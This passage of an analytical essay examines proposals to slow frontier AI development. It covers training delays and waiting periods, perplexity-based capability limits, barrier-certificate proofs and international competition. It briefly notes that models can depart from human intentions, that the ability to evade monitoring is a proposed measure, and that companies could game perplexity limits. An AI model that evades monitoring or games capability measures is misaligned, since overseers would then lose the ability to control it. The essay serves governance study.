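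A capability threshold forbids training or deploying models above some level. Researchers can keep finding better algorithms while the threshold is in place, as they can during a hardware shortage, so capability may jump when the threshold rises.

### Six weeks and 14 days

Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

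Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Anthropic is delaying a training run without stopping its research. The AI Futures Project estimates that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In the project's model, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), coding is automated when effective compute reaches the required level. Delaying one run doesn't reduce the supply of chips or stop the search for better algorithms, and training that starts in January can use whatever researchers discover before then.

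What Anthropic does lose is six weeks of research help from the new model. If that model would make progress s times as fast as the old one, the delay costs

42 days × (1 − 1/s)

This simplified calculation is not the project's own. With s = 1.06, the time lost is 2.4 days, in line with the estimate. With s = 1.3 it is about ten days, and with s = 2 it is 21. The estimate is low because the delay happens once, when one more model changes the pace of research only modestly.

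Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. If the postponed run were the first to produce dangerous capabilities, those capabilities could arrive almost six weeks late. Anthropic can use the idle chips for experiments, which shortens the delay. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which lengthens it.

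The 14-day wait may matter more. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Anthropic's commitment to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. Amodei also proposes a legal minimum wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen.

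Lifland's estimates for two milestones appear below, along with a third from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the same group's model.

| Wait before research use | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
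| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60) |

The waits repeat, which explains part of the difference from the training delay. Later models should also speed up research by more, so each wait should set research back further. If a new model doubles the pace, a single 14-day wait sets research back seven days. The setback is always less than the full 14 days because researchers keep using their best existing model, which Gould and Bostock note is only slightly behind.

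These are medians from wide distributions, and Lifland assumes that the company keeps the rule throughout the takeoff. For the longer waits, he also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Anthropic calls its own 14-day wait an experiment.

Even so, the delays fall short of what Amodei wants. According to Gould and Bostock, Amodei's earlier essay argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and a 60-day wait gains about four months. Häggström assumes six more generations of Claude after recursive self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each would add at most 12 weeks in total.

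The waiting period only lengthens the time between generations, so Amodei's comparison of it to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" is misleading. A control rod absorbs neutrons, which lowers a reactor's multiplication factor and can bring it below 1. To work like a control rod, a rule would have to limit how much new models contribute to research, however long ago the company trained them.

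More spending on safety isn't necessarily a brake either. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that can take compute for safety from its customers or from its capability research. Only the second option delays new capabilities. In Gan's baseline, taking compute from customers early on still cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, within one percentage point of the best tested rule that also cuts research. Those figures depend on how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody knows. Gan also treats the compute supply as already committed, so the model leaves out the money for future chips that the laboratory loses by serving fewer customers.

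### Choosing a sensor

Limiting a model's capability requires a way to measure it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and better predictions bring it closer to 1. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's pretraining loss.

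Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would agree not to pass a limit based on perplexity and other measurements until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. That window is only 3 percent wide, so companies would have to measure log-perplexity very consistently.

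A brake that uses perplexity as its sensor can act early, because developers can measure perplexity before a model goes through reinforcement learning or helps with any research. Perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on training compute would miss. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it much better than compute alone.

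Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that basing a limit on pretraining loss has three drawbacks. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) summarises them with Kaplan's figures.

Pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability scale. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, whose losses are also roughly equal but whose scores differ by 22 points. If Anthropic's scale resembles the ECI, on which ten times the training compute adds about 15 points, pretraining loss failed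 to reflect a gain equivalent to roughly 30 times the compute.

Companies could also game the measure. According to Kaplan, changes to training can make the loss look worse without making the model weaker, so companies could evade the limit while giving up almost nothing. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that a developer could build a very capable model that doesn't use the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z appeared, which would worsen its perplexity far more than it reduced its usefulness.

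Kaplan also objects that the limit would change what companies work on. If they could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic also replied that companies could use the time to find better training methods. Capability could then jump further once the limit rose.

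Comparing companies is also a problem, though an easier one. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 130. If one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.72. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove the difference, provided that both companies use the same test text.

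Larsen and colleagues conclude that a perplexity limit would be good but weaker than other proposals. It is still harder to game than a rule that lets a company proceed once it has written a convincing safety case, because perplexity is a concrete number. Kaplan wants to add three measures: capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Only the last comes close to measuring recursive gain, and it is the one nobody yet measures well. A rule that took effect when perplexity or any of these three measures reached its limit would be harder to evade but would cause more false alarms.

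### What a proof would require

A mathematical guarantee that a brake will work would be better than an estimate. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) offer one in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, together with control policies such as power caps, throttling and evaluation gates. Their central assumption is that capability x obeys

dx/dt ≤ Φ(x) × φ(t)

Here Φ(x) describes how strongly capability speeds up its own improvement, and φ(t) is the rate at which the hardware can do useful work, given its power, cooling and bandwidth.

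Suppose a power cap holds φ constant. If Φ(x) = x, capability grows at most exponentially and never becomes infinite. If Φ(x) = x^1.1, capability can become infinite at a finite date, as in the earlier example with a total elasticity of 1.1, and halving the power would only postpone that date. A power cap therefore prevents an explosion driven by ever more hardware, but not one driven by software with a loop gain above 1.

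The result also does not rule out very fast growth. Capability could double every week forever without violating the theorem, because it would still be finite on every date.

For a stricter limit, Jafari and colleagues use barrier certificates, which are proofs that a system starting in a safe region cannot leave it. Such a proof shows that the controls can always stop outward movement near the region's edge, without predicting the system's whole future path.

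Suppose the safe limit is a capability of 100 and the laboratory stands at 90. A rule caps the rate of growth at any moment, in points per year, at twice the remaining distance to the limit. The maximum rate is therefore 20 points a year at 90, two at 99 and zero at 100. If everyone obeys the rule, capability can approach 100 but never pass it, however strong the feedback is.

The proof fails if the measurements are late. If the readings are six months old, the laboratory appears to stay at 90 for the first half-year, so the rule lets it keep moving at 20 points a year. It reaches 100 after six months and 105 after a year. By the delay equation for late corrections, a laboratory that starts from rest would stay below the limit only if the readings were no more than about two months old. Starting the brake at a lower capability level can help. If capability can rise by at most 30 points a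 year and six months pass between a measurement and an effective stop, the brake must begin at least 15 points below the limit. This margin depends on the maximum speed, which nobody can be sure of in an accelerating loop.

To apply such a proof to a real laboratory, an inspector would need timely measurements of every relevant capability and a reliable upper bound on how fast each can rise. The inspector would also need the power to stop progress at the limit, including research on undeclared chips or with copied models. Jafari and colleagues assume that progress is smooth, and leave sudden jumps, randomness and interaction between several developers to future work. These are large omissions, because new training methods can cause jumps and several companies are developing frontier models at once.

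Their suggested measure of capability is also a problem because it has an upper limit. It combines a model's errors on a fixed set of benchmarks, each relative to the lowest possible error. If a reference model makes three times the minimum error, capability can rise by at most ln(3), or about 1.1 units, before errors reach the minimum. Capability on this scale therefore can't become infinite, even without a brake, but a model with perfect scores could still be improving at other tasks.

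Jafari and colleagues also propose measuring the total elasticity and treating values of 1 or less as safe. The elasticity depends on how one rescales the benchmark errors, although they state that it doesn't. A score that rises at a constant rate has an elasticity of 0, while the exponential of the same score has an elasticity of 1. A regulator could therefore make a company pass or fail by choosing a different scale. This problem doesn't affect the general theorems, but it refutes the claim that operators can apply them directly to logged benchmark data.

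### Rivals and late brakes

A company that slows down alone risks falling behind its competitors. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warned that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They said the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development do not yet exist, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them.

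One laboratory's restraint can still affect the joint loop. In the earlier example of two laboratories, halving one laboratory's internal gain would lower the joint gain from 1.1 to 0.96. But the joint gain cannot be lower than either laboratory's internal gain, so if a rival is above the threshold by itself, restraint by others cannot bring the system below the threshold.

Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day waiting period would delay the automation of most white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. That delay could use up about 30 to 80 percent of the American lead if Chinese developers didn't slow down at all, though they might slow down somewhat because they learn from American research.

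*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. Much of the disagreement is about how long safety research will take. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, and expects the work to take many years, far longer than any American lead.

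Some brakes are much easier to enforce than others. Inspectors can count chips and meter electricity, though they would also have to establish what the chips were doing. To enforce a waiting period, they would need records of which model did which work and a workable way to distinguish capabilities research from other work. A new model that writes training data or fixes a safety tool may also help develop its successor. Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators in every frontier company and giving them roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

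Even good access may not produce a clear warning. Much of the confidential evidence that METR saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain what to conclude from it. The loop could speed up considerably while a regulator waits for clearer evidence. In the earlier calculation, a loop above the threshold reached 1.7 times its original pace after one year and 4.3 times after two. A regulator who waited for a year of clear acceleration, then took another year to pass and enforce a rule, would be trying to slow a process moving two and a half times as fast as when the evidence came in. A trigger based on how much each new model adds to research productivity could take effect sooner, because that figure can pass the threshold before the acceleration becomes obvious.
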